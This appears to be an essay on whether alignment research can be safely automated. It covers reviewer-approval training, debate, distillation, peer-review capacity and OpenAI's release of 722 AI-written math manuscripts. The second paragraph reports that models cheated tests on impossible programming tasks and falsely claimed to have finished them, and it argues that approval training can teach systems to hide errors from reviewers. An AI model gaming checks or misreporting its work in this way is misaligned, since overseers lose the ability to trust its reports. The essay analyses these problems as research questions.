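- AI systems produce so much research that people can't see all the connections between the results.
- A solution may rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow.

Training an AI system on reviewers' approval can lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch and still reduce the number they miss. Suppose a body of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. Now suppose training teaches the system to avoid each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. About 9 obvious and 9 subtle errors remain. Reviewers catch half of these and miss the other 9.

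In this example, training on approval makes each piece of research safer. The training becomes a problem if the system writes far more research, since ten times as much would leave 90 missed errors, or if it teaches the system new ways to look convincing. People may also trust the research too much because reviewers find so little wrong with it. The paper has some evidence that systems learn to hide failure. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. People can still catch most such behaviour, so the argument depends on it becoming harder to catch.

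There are two main ideas for training systems to do these tasks well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, a system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test. But somebody has to judge the new test to find out whether the skill has carried over. The other idea is to break a hard question into easier ones, as debate does. Some of the easier questions will still require judgement, though, and no existing method combines the answers properly when their errors are related. An argument can also be so long that nobody can find the false step.

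Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can automate the easier research first and then use it to improve how they judge the rest. AI systems could run thousands of experiments on how well non-experts, with AI help, judge questions whose answers experts already know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends similar experiments. Carlsmith admits these methods may have limits, and he doubts they would let crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

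In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. Carlsmith replied that a lot of alignment research still resembles biology or physics, where people judge results fairly well. He also expects companies to work on the difficulties of judging research, because they will want to automate other sciences too. The objection is still serious, because an agent that looks for ways to make another system misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. A poor decision could make a well-run experiment misleading.

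One proposal in the paper is close to distillation. An AI system would replace a large body of research with a few new papers that contain as much as possible of its findings. A second system would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and training would reward summaries that let it do so. People could then keep up with research they would never have time to read. This would be a real advance in sharing understanding, but a summary that scores well would also reproduce the mistakes in the original papers. A system may also learn well from a summary that a person can't understand.

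### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. It is responding to what it calls the "big" claim, that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable.

A field could have brilliant researchers who understand one another perfectly and still make little progress if no organisation has the staff, rules or authority to check their work and act on it. More intelligence or better explanations would not remove that obstacle.

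According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research rewards good average scores and gives little credit for negative results or for attacking a claim, and researchers share their materials selectively. Alignment needs researchers to look for the worst case and to let several teams try to break each result. Averages can hide the failures that matter most. A model that behaves well on 99.9% of requests still fails a thousand times a day if it handles a million.

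Peer review is also weak. *An alignment journal coming soon*, which sets out a plan for a new journal, points out that reviewers get little reward for their work and that some kinds of alignment research have no suitable pool of reviewers. Online forums publish ideas quickly, but they don't certify quality, and their users' attention follows fashion. Belinda Mo, in a paper listed among the *2026 position papers* (2026) of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, adds that peer review assumes that others can question and punish authors, which they can't do with AI agents.

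Suppose researchers write 500 papers a year, which is as many as reviewers can check. If AI systems raise the number of papers to 5,000, reviewers must either ignore 90% of them or give each one a tenth of the attention. More reviewers would help with this, but better AI authors would not. A participant in the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also expected human researchers to become the bottleneck once agents can do much of the experimental work. They suggested building a good interface so that people could learn more from AI-written research in the time they have.

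AI systems could also do some of the reviewing, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. If people could rely on AI reviewers, the capacity to check research would grow as AI systems became more capable, and the big claim would be partly right. But people may also misjudge how far to trust an AI reviewer.

The institutional explanation is therefore most convincing for research that people know how to check but lack the time or incentive to check. An independent team could repeat the work of Chen and colleagues, for instance, if someone paid for it. The explanation is weaker for conceptual research. Even a journal with well-paid reviewers might accept a persuasive but false argument that a system is safe, because the reviewers would not know how to check it.

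### 722 manuscripts in mathematics

Mathematics already has a large supply of AI-written research, and much better ways to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, selected the results it considered most significant, and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

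The results claimed in OpenAI's AI-written math papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem concerning which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that dated from the 1940s. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed these results. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed them either. The group had recommended that companies publish their prompts, but OpenAI did not.

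About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean that a computer could check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. An earlier OpenAI release, in August, had complete Lean proofs for all ten of its results, Quartz (2026) reported.

Human readers had to check the results that had no Lean version, and some of these soon needed correction. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof contained a sign error, leaving 719. It revised fourteen others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. The quick response suggests that the correction process works, but one day of checking cannot show how many errors remain.

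Checking the manuscripts by hand would take much longer than producing them, a concern mathematicians also raise in Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). If a specialist needed 40 hours for each of the 719 manuscripts, checking them all would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Many important proofs take far longer than that to check. OpenAI says it will add Lean versions, which can reduce this work.

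Lean does much less to help people understand the results. Someone who knows only that a theorem is valid can cite it and build on its conclusion, but understanding the proof would also let them say which assumptions it needs, what goes wrong without them, and whether the same idea would solve a different problem. Techno-Science points out that a Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

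Some evidence suggests that mathematicians can absorb individual AI results quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof had inspired further work in both fields by August. This is OpenAI's account of its own success, and it concerns one striking result that many people had reason to study.

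Mathematicians can't give that much attention to hundreds of results at once. A department that held one seminar a week, each on a different family, would need about seven years to cover all 372. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. It promised better explanations and citations in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the company also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the main results.

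In this part of mathematics, AI systems have made proofs plentiful, and the time and skill people need to understand them are now scarcer. People who blame slow progress on the difficulty of sharing understanding would expect this. But it happened only after AI systems became able to find the proofs, and on problems with exact statements and reliable ways to check an answer. AI systems may also make proofs easier to understand, because a model that can find a proof might be able to explain it to anyone who asks. Researchers could test this by having mathematicians study a proof with such a model's help and then solve a related problem without it.
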